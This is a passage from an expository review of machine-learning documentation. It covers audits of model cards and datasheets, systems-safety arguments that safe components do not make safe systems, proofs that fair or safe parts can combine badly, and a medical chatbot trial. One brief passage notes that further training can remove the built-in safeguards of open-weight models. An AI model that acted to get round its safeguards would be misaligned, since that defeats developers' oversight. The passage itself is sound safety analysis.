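Many of the existing sections were thin. Liang and colleagues grouped the sentences in each section by topic and found test results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections. Since 15.4% of cards had such a section, only about 4% of all cards contained results that the method could detect. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers removed tables, a likely place for test scores, before the analysis. When developers reported results, they tended to give one average for the whole test set, although Mitchell and colleagues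 had designed the model card around results for separate groups.

Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 got it from the software that trained the model, which automatically inserted an estimate of the carbon emissions. Gebru and colleagues had warned against automating datasheets because it spares the creator from thinking. It did so here, but without it almost no card would have had the information.

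### Audits by human readers

A keyword search can't show whether a paragraph is useful or empty, so other researchers read the documents themselves. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) assessed 132 documents: 50 model cards from Hugging Face, 24 from the code-sharing site GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 GitHub documents that didn't claim to be model cards. They first tried to judge how well each document covered a topic, but the raters disagreed too often, so they used 22 yes-or-no questions about whether a piece of information was present.

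For 18 of the 22 questions, the answer was "no" for more than half of the documents. Only 32% named uses for which the model was unsuitable, and 35% discussed ethics or bias. Fewer than 10% supported the ethical discussion with a measurement. The cards from companies and GitHub were fuller than those from Hugging Face, which contained about as much as the documents that made no claim to be model cards. Hugging Face had labeled everyone's text file "Model Card", but the label apparently had not changed what people wrote.

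Bhat and colleagues also give examples of how little information could earn a "yes". One question asked whether a document described the inputs that the model was built for. A card on Hugging Face described its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (BERT is a language model from Google), which suggests that the input should be Dutch text but doesn't specify whether it should be news, reviews or chat. In its card for PeopleNet, which finds people in pictures, Nvidia warns that the model may fail on anything smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects that are more than 20% hidden, and in dim light. The PeopleNet card is more useful because an engineer planning to mount a camera in a car park could act on its warnings.

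Datasets had similar gaps. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four websites, for *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published at a 2023 conference). They took most of their yes-or-no questions from *Datasheets for Datasets* and looked only at each dataset's download page. Very few datasets had more than half of the information they looked for.

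Of the 100 pages, 92% described the data and 95% described the tasks people had already used it for, but only 2% named a use to avoid. Only two of the 38 datasets about people had any information on consent. None of the pages analysed how the dataset might affect the people in it or listed known errors.

Rondina and colleagues noticed that the websites had a large influence on what was documented. All the datasets on OpenML and the UCI repository had a licence, while only 48% of those on Hugging Face did. But every page on Hugging Face had information about updates, and no page on OpenML or UCI did. People filled in the fields each website provided, so a website can improve documentation by adding a field, at least for simple facts like a licence.

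### Counts from 2024 to 2026

There are far more model cards now than in 2022, but many developers copy the text about risks. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, analysed 450,000 cards that were on Hugging Face in July 2024. About 64,000 of them (14%) mentioned risks, and 96% of those had the same wording as another card. Only 2,672 cards, or 0.6% of the total, had distinct text about risks.

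Copying a warning from an existing model's documentation can be reasonable. Developers often make a new model by training an existing one a little further, and the new model may well keep the old one's biases, in which case the warning would still apply. But if a developer retrains a general language model to sort job applications, the copied warning won't mention job applicants.

Two later studies give a more favourable impression of the documents, partly because they used different samples and methods. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 Hugging Face cards and rated each of 11 topics as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, about 60% bias and about 60% unsuitable uses, though often superficially. Only about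 20% covered interpretability, or how people can understand the model's workings.

The two studies examined different sets of cards, so their results don't show that the share with an evaluation rose from 15% to over 90% in three years. Liang and colleagues counted every card on the site, including those that hobbyists uploaded and forgot, whereas Mamirov and colleagues chose 100 cards to span different types and sizes of model. The cards are also hard to compare automatically. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in their sample, including 97 for information about how to use a model, so a keyword search can easily miss a section.

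*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Anyone can download and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. All but two of the models had a card. The researchers searched the cards for keywords about risks, using a list of topics from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and found safety-specific information in 75.2% of cases. But many safety passages were general disclaimers, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", and did not explain what anyone had tested or how the model had failed.

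Only 21.2% of the 500 models had an acceptable use policy, a set of rules about what people may do with the model. Many of the others came with standard open-source licences that let people use the software for any purpose. The developer of such a model can write on the card that nobody should use it for medical diagnosis, but has little legal power to stop a company that does.

How much these cards said about safety varied with the developer but not with the model's popularity. Meta and Google wrote more about safety than Alibaba did for its Qwen models. Liang and colleagues did find that popular models had longer cards, averaging 521 words for the 100 most downloaded models compared with 191 for all cards. The two findings are compatible if popular models have better cards than obscure ones but differ little among themselves. Bhat and colleagues likewise found no significant difference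 between the cards of the top 100 models on Hugging Face and those of the next 270.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Other researchers score companies instead of single documents. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in 2023, rates developers of foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Its 100 indicators cover the data, labour and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and what happens after release. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. Seven submitted reports about their own practices, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six.

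The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power, how people used their models, and the effects of that use. They published many test results, but no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being good at the task, so readers need this information to interpret the results section of a card.

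Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, describes the change as a decline in transparency. This is partly right, since some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025. However, the group of companies also changed, and so did the test. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, the researchers added indicators and made several others stricter.

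Such scores depend heavily on the choice of questions. In a separate exercise, Mamirov and colleagues had three language models rate the public documentation of 50 AI models, with the majority deciding each rating. xAI scored about 80%, among the best, in the same month that it tied for last place in the transparency index. Their ranking gives 45% of its weight to safety tests and critical risks, such as help with biological weapons, and only 15% to training data. The transparency index has 34 indicators on the resources that go into a model, including 12 on how the company acquired its data. A company that publishes safety tests but conceals its data can therefore do well in their ranking and badly in the index.

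None of these audits checked whether the documents were true. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which applies even more strongly to keyword searches. If the card for the hypothetical news site's classifier gave a false positive rate of 1.1% when the real rate was 5%, every method described so far would still count the figure as present.

### An experiment with download counts

Liang and colleagues tested whether detailed model cards affect which models people choose. They selected 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged nearly 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The researchers uploaded 26 of them in one week of November 2022 and 16 in the next. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before the upload with those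 in the three weeks after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of the new cards on downloads. Downloads might rise for every model because the site is growing, so the researchers subtracted the change in the comparison group from the change in the group with new cards.

Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. The first batch, though larger at 26 models, showed no effect, since its downloads rose by 2.2% and those of the comparison group by 2.4%.

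Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after both uploads, and a holiday should also have reduced downloads in the comparison group. With so few models, chance could account for much of the difference between the batches. The researchers call for larger, randomised studies.

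Even a clear rise in downloads would be weak evidence of safer use. A card might attract people because it includes sample code they can copy. A good card should also sometimes reduce downloads. If the toxicity classifier's card warned that the model often mistakes harmless comments about gay people for abuse, some sites should choose another model.

### Prompting developers to think about ethics

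Bhat and colleagues built DocML to improve documents while developers were still working on the model. It is an add-on for the notebook software in which many data scientists write code. It displays the sections of a model card beside the code, explains each section when the user points to it, links to good examples, and warns about empty sections before the user exports the card.

Sixteen people with experience of such notebooks took part in a test, eight with DocML and eight without. After learning about model cards, they all received a notebook with an incomplete card, chose between two models, and completed the documentation. Later, they built a new model and updated the card. They had about 20 minutes for each of the two tasks.

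Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, such as a note that the model used race and ethnicity as inputs. Nobody in the other group did. This is encouraging, but the numbers are tiny. If the tool had no effect and the same three people would have written about ethics anyway, there would still be a one-in-ten chance that all three had been assigned to the DocML group.

DocML didn't help people notice false statements. Bhat and colleagues gave everyone a card that contradicted the notebook in three places, so each group of eight had 24 errors to correct. The group with DocML corrected nine, and the group without it corrected ten. Prompts about missing sections may lead to fuller cards without making them more accurate.

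The researchers also point out that a laboratory is a poor place to study this kind of prompting, because they had just reminded both groups what a model card should contain, whereas developers at work have deadlines and no such reminder. Bhat and colleagues cite interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, who named documentation as one of the biggest challenges in turning a model into a product. According to those interviews, the documentation of public datasets was "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data".

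### What readers do with the documents

Developers often find the usual risk sections of model cards ambiguous, according to Rao and colleagues, who cite research by Crisan and colleagues on interactive model cards, which let readers probe a model's behaviour. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Bracamonte and colleagues in which people without expertise found long model cards harder to understand than short ones, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the short version.

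Rao and colleagues built RiskRAG, a tool that drafts a risk report for a model. It searches for the cards of similar models and for reports of real AI accidents, then uses a language model to rewrite the risks it finds to fit the new model and several possible uses. To check the search, the researchers tested how many of the risks in well-written cards it could recover. When it drew on the ten most similar cards, it recovered 75% of them, but only 20% of the risks it retrieved matched anything in the original card. After examining ten models by hand, they concluded that most of the additional risks were relevant and missing from the original cards.

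They then asked 50 developers to write an email to a manager recommending a particular model for screening job applicants. Each developer saw a RiskRAG report for one model and the risk sections of an ordinary card for another. Most of the developers (74%) preferred RiskRAG. The developers rated it higher for the range of risks it covered and for its advice on reducing them, but not significantly higher for relevance to the task.

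In a larger study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models for writing photo descriptions or broadcast subtitles. They chose once, read about a real accident and the risks of both models, and then chose again. Developers and designers gave significantly better explanations after reading RiskRAG reports than after reading ordinary cards. The media professionals' explanations improved too, but not significantly.

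"Better" meant that the explanation named more risks, proposed more remedies and weighed them more clearly. People who have just read a longer list of risks can name more of them, so part of this improvement may be repetition of what they read. The study also does not show whether anyone chose a safer model, because the researchers deliberately picked pairs with no right answer. Confidence fell after people read the reports, which the researchers suggest is a sign of greater caution. But it also fell among people who read ordinary cards, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

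Bogucka and colleagues studied a different kind of document, a one-page card about a whole AI system and its effects on people. The study used two hypothetical supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads licence plates. The 235 participants were developers, compliance experts and members of the public. Each participant read the card for one system and a longer report on the other, and wrote an email after each document for or against adopting that system. Two researchers rated the emails without knowing which document the writer had used. The emails averaged 3.33 out of 5 with the card and 2.12 with the report, and participants also finished faster with the card.

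The card and the report had essentially the same content, so the result is good evidence that layout and brevity matter. The study did not test whether people decide better with a document than without one, because everyone had a document. Another limitation is that the raters judged how well people argued, and someone can argue well for installing a system that later treats customers unfairly.

### Badly written documents and documents about one component

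The audits support the complaint that people fill in these documents badly. Websites, companies and regulators can improve this by adding fields to a form, checking entries or requiring tests. But the objection that risk lies in the whole system would remain even if every developer completed every section honestly.

Auditors can't settle that second complaint by counting sections, because their checklists mostly cover components. For example, in *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) collected 43 ethical requirements for model documentation from 26 guidelines and other sources, then looked for them in ten cards, five of which earlier researchers had praised. All ten described the quality of the data, the training or the results, but none described measures against outside attacks. Puhlfürß and colleagues deliberately excluded matters that concern only the wider system,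 such as whether disabled people can use it, so a card could meet all 43 requirements and still omit those matters. Similarly, the news site's editors could have full and correct answers to all 22 of Bhat and colleagues' questions and still not know how long the queue for their reviewers will get.

None of these studies followed models into use to measure whether documentation reduces harm. The researchers counted sections, downloads, ratings and arguments instead. Chae and colleagues list this as an open question and propose comparing how often people misuse models with good and poor documentation. They warn that cause and effect would be hard to establish. A company that documents its models carefully probably also builds them carefully, so its models might cause less harm even if nobody read the documentation.

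## Arguments and proofs about judging a whole from its parts

Critics of component documents take most of their reasoning from engineers who work on spacecraft, aircraft and chemical plants, and some of it from mathematical proofs.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Many of the critics draw on Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), which distinguishes reliability from safety, though people often treat them as the same. Reliability is the probability that a thing meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are events that cause an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Engineers judge reliability against a specification, which can be wrong.

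One example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced false signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was normal for those legs. The software interpreted the signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, so neither failed in the engineering sense. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. More reliable legs or software would not have prevented it, so having highly reliable parts is not enough to make a system safe.

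Reliable parts aren't necessary for safety either. Old railway signals had a weighted arm that dropped to "stop" if the cable broke, so a broken cable delayed trains but didn't cause collisions. Human operators sometimes prevent an accident by ignoring a procedure that doesn't suit the circumstances. Reliability can even work against safety. A stronger tank bursts less often, but at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse.

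Leveson concludes that safety is an emergent property. A technician can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but whether the valve is safe depends on the rest of the plant, so a statement about the "safety of the valve" is meaningless without that context. Leveson qualifies this contrast in a footnote, because heat or magnetic interference can also change a part's reliability. Such effects are more common in trained models, whose error rates can shift whenever the inputs differ from the test data. Even the reliability figures on a model card therefore hold only under certain conditions.

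Engineers often study parts separately with great success, and Leveson lists the conditions under which this works. The parts must not affect one another through feedback. Each part must behave the same way alone as in the whole, and the interactions must be simple enough to consider separately from the parts. Much of structural mechanics meets these conditions. A gas doesn't, but its molecules move so randomly that averages describe it well. Complex software and social systems fall in between, because they are too complex for a complete analysis and too structured for averages. A news site seems to belong there too, because the model's output changes its next input when a commenter gets a warning and respells the insult.

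In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist John Rushby is sceptical of the word "emergent". He gives the example of traffic jams, which look mysterious until one adds the rule that fast cars stuck behind slow ones have to brake. He argues that a property is emergent only until somebody explains it, and that surprising failures come from ignorance about the requirements, the components or their interactions. If he is right, documents about parts fall short because they leave out the interactions, which somebody could in principle document too.

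### The argument applied to AI

Dobbe applies Leveson's argument to AI using the example of predictive policing, in which a model forecasts where crimes will happen. Engineers can adjust the model until its outputs pass a bias test. But officers still decide whom to stop, and if they already over-police certain neighbourhoods, they will make more arrests there. Those arrests may then become training data for the next model. A test of the first model's outputs would not reveal this feedback loop, because the loop depends partly on what officers do.

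Dobbe also borrows Leveson's list of what a person needs to control a process: a goal, a way to act, feedback on the current state, and an understanding of how the process responds. On the hypothetical news site, the goal might be that no civil comment waits for more than a day. The editors can act by moving the threshold, and the length of the queue is their feedback. A model card mainly helps them understand how the process responds, and only for the part that happens inside the model.

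Real cases add some support. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2020) compares a well-known list of technical safety problems with events such as the fatal crashes of an Uber test car and a Tesla. It concludes that official reports rarely attribute such events to a technical malfunction alone and usually cite how users and institutions dealt with the technology. This is a short workshop paper about a few chosen cases, so it can't show how common the pattern is. The crashes are also less clear-cut examples than the Mars Polar Lander, because the software in both cars failed to recognise what was ahead. Raji and Dobbe answer that the companies should have expected such mistakes, and that the measures for catching them didn't work.

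Kroll and colleagues state the general lesson as "safe components do not imply safe systems", but they still call component tests a "necessary but insufficient" precondition for assessing a system. This is compatible with Leveson's claim that reliability is unnecessary for safety. An engineer can build a safe system around a bad sensor but has to know that the sensor is bad, which is a good reason to keep writing model cards.

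Kroll and colleagues count model-focused documentation among the "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" because they worry that people carry out the steps of risk management for their own sake, for example by filling in a document afterwards just to meet a requirement. Having many irrelevant or incorrect documents can be worse than having none, because they hide the few facts that matter. They add that documents can be crucial if an organisation uses them to work through its design choices, deployment decisions and incidents. They prefer traceability, in which each record serves a particular review or handover, to a general call for transparency.

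It is fair to call the documents "unvalidated", since researchers have not yet measured whether they reduce harm, but "ritual" goes further than the evidence, because nobody has shown that they are useless. Kroll and colleagues call it an empirical question whether documents improve the communication of risk. Some of their recommendations are also unvalidated. For instance, they acknowledge that the link between diverse teams and safety needs more empirical study.

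### What a model cannot know about its user

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) reach a similar conclusion by considering misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that a model often lacks the information to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. For example, a phishing email tricks someone into opening a malicious web page or attachment, but its text may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The harmful content is on the linked page, which the model never sees, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

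People can also withhold context on purpose. Someone who wants to mislead the public can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing later. More tests of the model would not help, because the same summary could serve an honest or a dishonest purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences, such as email scanners and lists of malicious addresses, where the attack arrives.

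They grant exceptions for outputs that are harmful whatever anyone does with them, such as sexual images of children, and for memorised copyrighted text, which is also a problem in itself. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. Even so, they think many developers are right to block all nude images, because the burden on harmless users is acceptable, whereas refusing to write any email would be absurd. So whether a rule inside the model makes sense depends partly on how much harmless use it would block.

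Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their argument applies less strongly to bias, toxicity and accidents than to misuse, and that it makes sense to study models when the worry is bad legal or medical advice. This matters for model cards, which mostly report errors and bias. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, could find Perspective's problem with the word "gay" by testing the classifier alone. The argument also depends on how much context a model has. An AI agent that writes the email and builds the page behind the link has far more context than a model that only writes the email, unless the criminal divides the job among several agents.

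O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment context, and that blanket statements against either kind are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor say that testing and aligning models isn't useless. O'Keefe is discussing where to intervene, while they are largely discussing where questions about safety can be answered. On the news site, only the editors can find out how much the classifier's bias harms their readers, but the best remedy may still be to retrain the classifier.

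Developers who publish their model's parameters have fewer places to intervene. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* points out that refusal training and input filters can plausibly work only while people use a model through an interface that its developer monitors. It proposes filtering the training data instead, so that the safeguard is harder to remove. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, nobody can recall the parameters once they are public, and users can get around built-in safeguards by training the model further.

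At release, the developer of an open-weight model can therefore assess little except the model and guesses about how people will use it. Component-level assessment matters more in this case because it is the developer's last chance to hold the model back, but it can't reveal what will happen in thousands of systems that don't exist yet. *Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, recommends combining controls on the training data, the model and the deployed system, because each kind tends to fail in its own way when used alone. A developer who releases the parameters gives up control over the deployed system.

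### One model card, two news sites

On a friendlier site, a larger share of the comments that a model holds back are civil, and a short formula gives the exact relation. Suppose a toxicity classifier's model card gives a true positive rate of t = 0.9, which means that the model holds back 90% of toxic comments, and a false positive rate of f = 0.05. Let p be the share of a site's comments that are toxic. Then a fraction pt of all comments are toxic and held back, and a fraction (1 − p)f are civil and held back. Precision is the share of held comments that really are toxic:

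precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Two sites that each get 10,000 comments a day install this model with the same threshold. On site A, 20% of comments are toxic, and on site B, 1% are.

| | Site A (p = 20%) | Site B (p = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments held back | 1,800 | 90 |
| Civil comments held back | 400 | 495 |
| All comments held back | 2,200 | 585 |
| Precision | 82% | 15% |
| Toxic comments published | 200 | 10 |

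The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. The odds that a held comment is toxic equal the odds that any given comment on the site is toxic, multiplied by t/f, which is 18 for this model. On site A the odds rise from 1:4 to 18:4, and on site B from 1:99 to 18:99. The model card provides the factor of 18 but not the starting odds, which depend on the site. For site B to reach site A's precision with the same true positive rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%.

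Site B's low precision doesn't show that its system is the more dangerous one. Its reviewers spend most of their time releasing harmless comments, which is tedious and may make them careless. But if each site has two reviewers who can together read 500 comments a day, the backlog grows by 85 comments a day on site B and by 1,700 on site A. How long comments wait depends on the number of reviewers, which precision doesn't take into account.

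This example shows how useful model cards can be, although it is usually given as an argument against relying on them. Once somebody at site B has labelled a random sample of comments to estimate p, the site can calculate its precision from p and two numbers on the card, without trying out the whole system. The calculation assumes that t and f are the same on both sites. They may not be, since abuse on a mostly polite site might consist of sarcasm that the model rarely catches.

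### Fair classifiers in an unfair combination

Combining components can cause problems even when every figure about them is correct. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) studies systems made of classifiers that are each fair on their own. It mainly uses individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances. This definition needs a measure, for each task, of how different two people are, from 0 to 1. A yes-or-no classifier is fair if the gap between any two people's chances of a yes is no larger than their difference on that measure.

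Their main example is a web page with room for one advertisement, where an employer competes with a seller of household goods. Suppose, with invented figures, that Ana and Ben are equally qualified for the job. The difference between them for the employer's task is 0, so the employer must bid for both with the same probability, say 0.8. Ana is much more likely to buy household goods, and the difference between them for the seller's task is 0.5. The seller bids for Ana with probability 0.6 and for Ben with probability 0.1. Both advertisers meet the definition.

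Now suppose that the two advertisers bid independently and the seller always bids higher when both bid. Ana sees the job advertisement only if the seller doesn't bid and the employer does, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. For Ben the probability is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. They are equally qualified, but Ben is more than twice as likely to see the advertisement.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that this can happen with any two tasks whose measures of difference are not trivial, and with any rule for choosing between two bids. The proof doesn't require prejudice, bad data or mistakes by either advertiser. But it shows only that some pairs of fair classifiers combine unfairly, not that most do, and the size of the effect in real advertising has to be measured. Dwork and Ilvento cite field studies in which other researchers observed such effects.

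They also found a remedy that leaves both classifiers unchanged. The page first picks an advertiser at random, regardless of who is looking, and then runs only that advertiser's classifier. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, Ana and Ben both see the job advertisement with probability 0.4. However, Ana's chance of seeing any advertisement falls from 0.92 to 0.70, and a website earns nothing from an empty space.

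The same two classifiers are unfair under one rule and fair under another, so a document about the classifiers alone couldn't show whether the page is fair. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of individual components aren't a safe basis for judging a system fair or unfair. They also show that seemingly unfair components can sometimes form a fair system.

Small differences can also add up when a person may need only one yes. Dwork and Ilvento mention college admissions as an example. If five colleges independently admit one student with probability 0.1 and a slightly better student with probability 0.2, the students' chances of at least one offer are 41% and 67%. The gap grows from 10 percentage points to 26, even though each college's decisions are fair under the definition, which allows a 10-point gap between these two students.

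### Safe capabilities in an unsafe combination

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a similar proof for the safety of AI agents that pool their capabilities. The proof starts from a list of capabilities, some of them forbidden, and a list of rules that specify which capabilities combine to produce another. A set of capabilities is safe if applying the rules to it repeatedly can never produce a forbidden one.

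The smallest counterexample needs three capabilities and one rule. Suppose one agent on the news site can look up subscribers' home addresses but can't publish anything, while another can publish replies but can't look up addresses. The rule is that reading an address and publishing text together create a third capability, publishing someone's address. The site forbids that, so each agent is safe alone but the two are unsafe together.

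The result depends on a rule with at least two preconditions. If every rule had only one, one agent alone could reach anything that two could reach together, and checking each agent separately would be enough. Spera admits that the mathematics isn't new, since logicians have long known the same structure and security engineers have for decades studied attackers who combine harmless permissions. The paper's contribution is to apply this mathematics to AI agents and to give methods for finding unsafe combinations. There is a provisional patent on the methods.

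Spera examined 900 recorded tasks in which AI agents used several tools, and found that 42.6% included a step that needed two or more capabilities together. Such steps are usually harmless, as in the paper's example of a travel itinerary that needs both a flight booking and a hotel booking. The conditions for the problem are therefore common, but the figure does not measure how often agents combine their capabilities to do harm.

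The model also leaves out safeguards. Adding a capability can only increase what the agents can reach, so the model can't represent a reviewer who blocks dangerous posts as making the system safer. Spera says better component design can't fix the failure, but in the smallest case an engineer could fix it by removing either agent's access. The engineer would have to look at both agents to know which access to remove. A computer can quickly check any particular combination if it has a full list of capabilities and rules, but nobody has such a list for a large language model.

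### When the parts are enough

Engineers can use assume-guarantee reasoning to draw conclusions about a whole from its parts. For each component, they write a guarantee of how it will behave if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. They then check that those assumptions follow from the other components' guarantees or from known facts about the outside world. The method works for a fixed arrangement of components and a property chosen in advance.

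Site B could apply it by hand. The model's assumptions are that at most 10,000 comments arrive each day, that at most 1% are toxic, and that the error rates on the card hold. Under these assumptions, it holds back no more than about 585 comments on an average day. The reviewers promise to decide on every comment within a day, assuming that no more than 500 are waiting. Since 585 is more than 500, the editors can see before they switch the system on that it won't work. Adding a third reviewer raises the limit to 750, so the system passes the check on ordinary days. The editors can also see which assumption a breaking news story would violate.

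Rushby explains how the method can fail even when every proof is correct. Engineers might verify that components A and B together have one property, and that A and C together have another, but overlook that C disturbs the interaction between A and B. Suppose the model and the reviewers together produce quick decisions, and the model together with a "please rewrite" prompt produces politer comments. If the prompt leads people to submit each comment three times, the queue will overflow when the model, reviewers and prompt are combined. Rushby says such surprises are why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete airplanes and engines.

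Rushby recommends making the assumptions true by design, using strict partitions so that components can interact only through the intended channels, and monitors that treat a component as failed when it breaks an assumption. Local properties may then combine "reasonably safely". Engineers know how to do this on a small scale, but large systems have too many properties and interactions to keep track of.

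Air traffic control is a successful large-scale example. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, attribute its safety to a design that deliberately separates the parts. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how aircraft pass between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. A controller can therefore manage one sector without knowing everything about the others.

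Redundancy is a simpler way to get a good whole from mediocre parts. If two classifiers each miss 10% of toxic comments and their mistakes are independent, a site that holds back anything either one flags will miss only 1%. But two models trained on the same comments will probably make many of the same mistakes. Redundancy can also make other errors more common. With independent mistakes, the false positive rate rises from 5% to 9.75%, and site B would hold back about 1,064 comments a day instead of 585.

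Extra safety equipment can cause an accident. Dulac and colleagues describe a 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of metal added as a safety feature broke off and blocked coolant flow, and part of the core melted. They consider redundancy one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safer, and prefer to remove hazards or simplify the design.

Industrial engineers also use safety integrity levels, which specify how dependable a protective function has to be. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four levels. A function that acts only when needed, such as closing a valve when the pressure rises, must fail in fewer than one in ten cases at level 1 and fewer than one in 10,000 at level 4. A supplier can work towards that target without studying the whole plant. But the plant's engineers first have to analyse its hazards to choose the level,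 so the target depends on knowledge of the whole plant. The classifier's 90%, by contrast, is just the result of training, and nobody derived it from what a news site can tolerate.

### Assumptions that machine learning documents leave out

Datasheets and model cards contain some of what assume-guarantee reasoning needs, but seldom in a form that another engineer could check.

| What the reasoning needs | What the documents usually offer |
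|---|---|
| A promise about behaviour under stated conditions | Average results on a test set |
| The range of inputs for which the promise holds | A description of the test data, and occasionally exact limits |
| The share of positive cases, such as toxic comments | At best, the share in the test data |
| A component that stays the same | A version number, which doesn't stop a provider from changing an online model |
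| The workload for whoever receives the output | No standard field |
| What to do when an assumption fails | General warnings and advice |

Some developers state specific limits, such as the exact pixel limit on Nvidia's PeopleNet card. Intended uses such as "helping human moderators" are much harder to check, because they leave out how many moderators a site needs and how quickly those moderators must respond.

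Part of the difficulty lies in machine learning itself. Leveson notes that without requirements there can be no failure, because any behaviour is acceptable. Programmers traditionally wrote down what their software had to do, but Kroll and colleagues say that people in machine learning have widely abandoned this practice, assuming that the technology is too new for it. A model's training examples show what its makers wanted in those cases, but they don't guarantee how it will behave in new ones.

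Developers could still add useful conditional statements without knowing anything about their customers. For example, the developer of the toxicity classifier could calculate from t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 alone that most of the comments the model holds back will be civil wherever fewer than about 5% of comments are toxic.

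## Experiments that test a model alone and then in use

The calculation for site B assumed that each reviewer reads 250 comments a day. It left out how well reviewers judge those comments, and whether a high score from the model makes them reject something they would otherwise have released. Researchers can measure both in an experiment by giving the same tasks to the model alone, to people alone and to people using the model, then comparing the results.

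### The Oxford trial of medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether large language models (LLMs) help people decide what to do when they feel ill (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in the autumn of 2024.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. For each, they agreed on the best course of action, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named every condition that seemed relevant. The researchers counted a participant's conditions as correct if at least one was on the four doctors' list.

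The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full text of the scenarios directly to the models.

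| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Better than people using a model | No significant difference from people using a model |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model. If a third of the model users' answers were correct, a little under half of the control group's were.

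Models alone outscored people using them by about 60 percentage points on identifying conditions, but by only about 12 on choosing a course of action. The scoring probably explains part of the larger gap, because a long list has more chances of including a match, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The course of action is the fairer comparison, since everyone had to pick one. GPT-4o and Command R+ did significantly better alone than people did with any model, while Llama 3's small lead could be due to chance. For a health service considering a chatbot, the comparison with the control group matters more, and it showed no benefit from using the chatbots.

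### Two places where information got lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find out where things went wrong. A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. The models found a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full text, but about 70% of the time when a person described the symptoms. Only about a third of participants' final answers included one.

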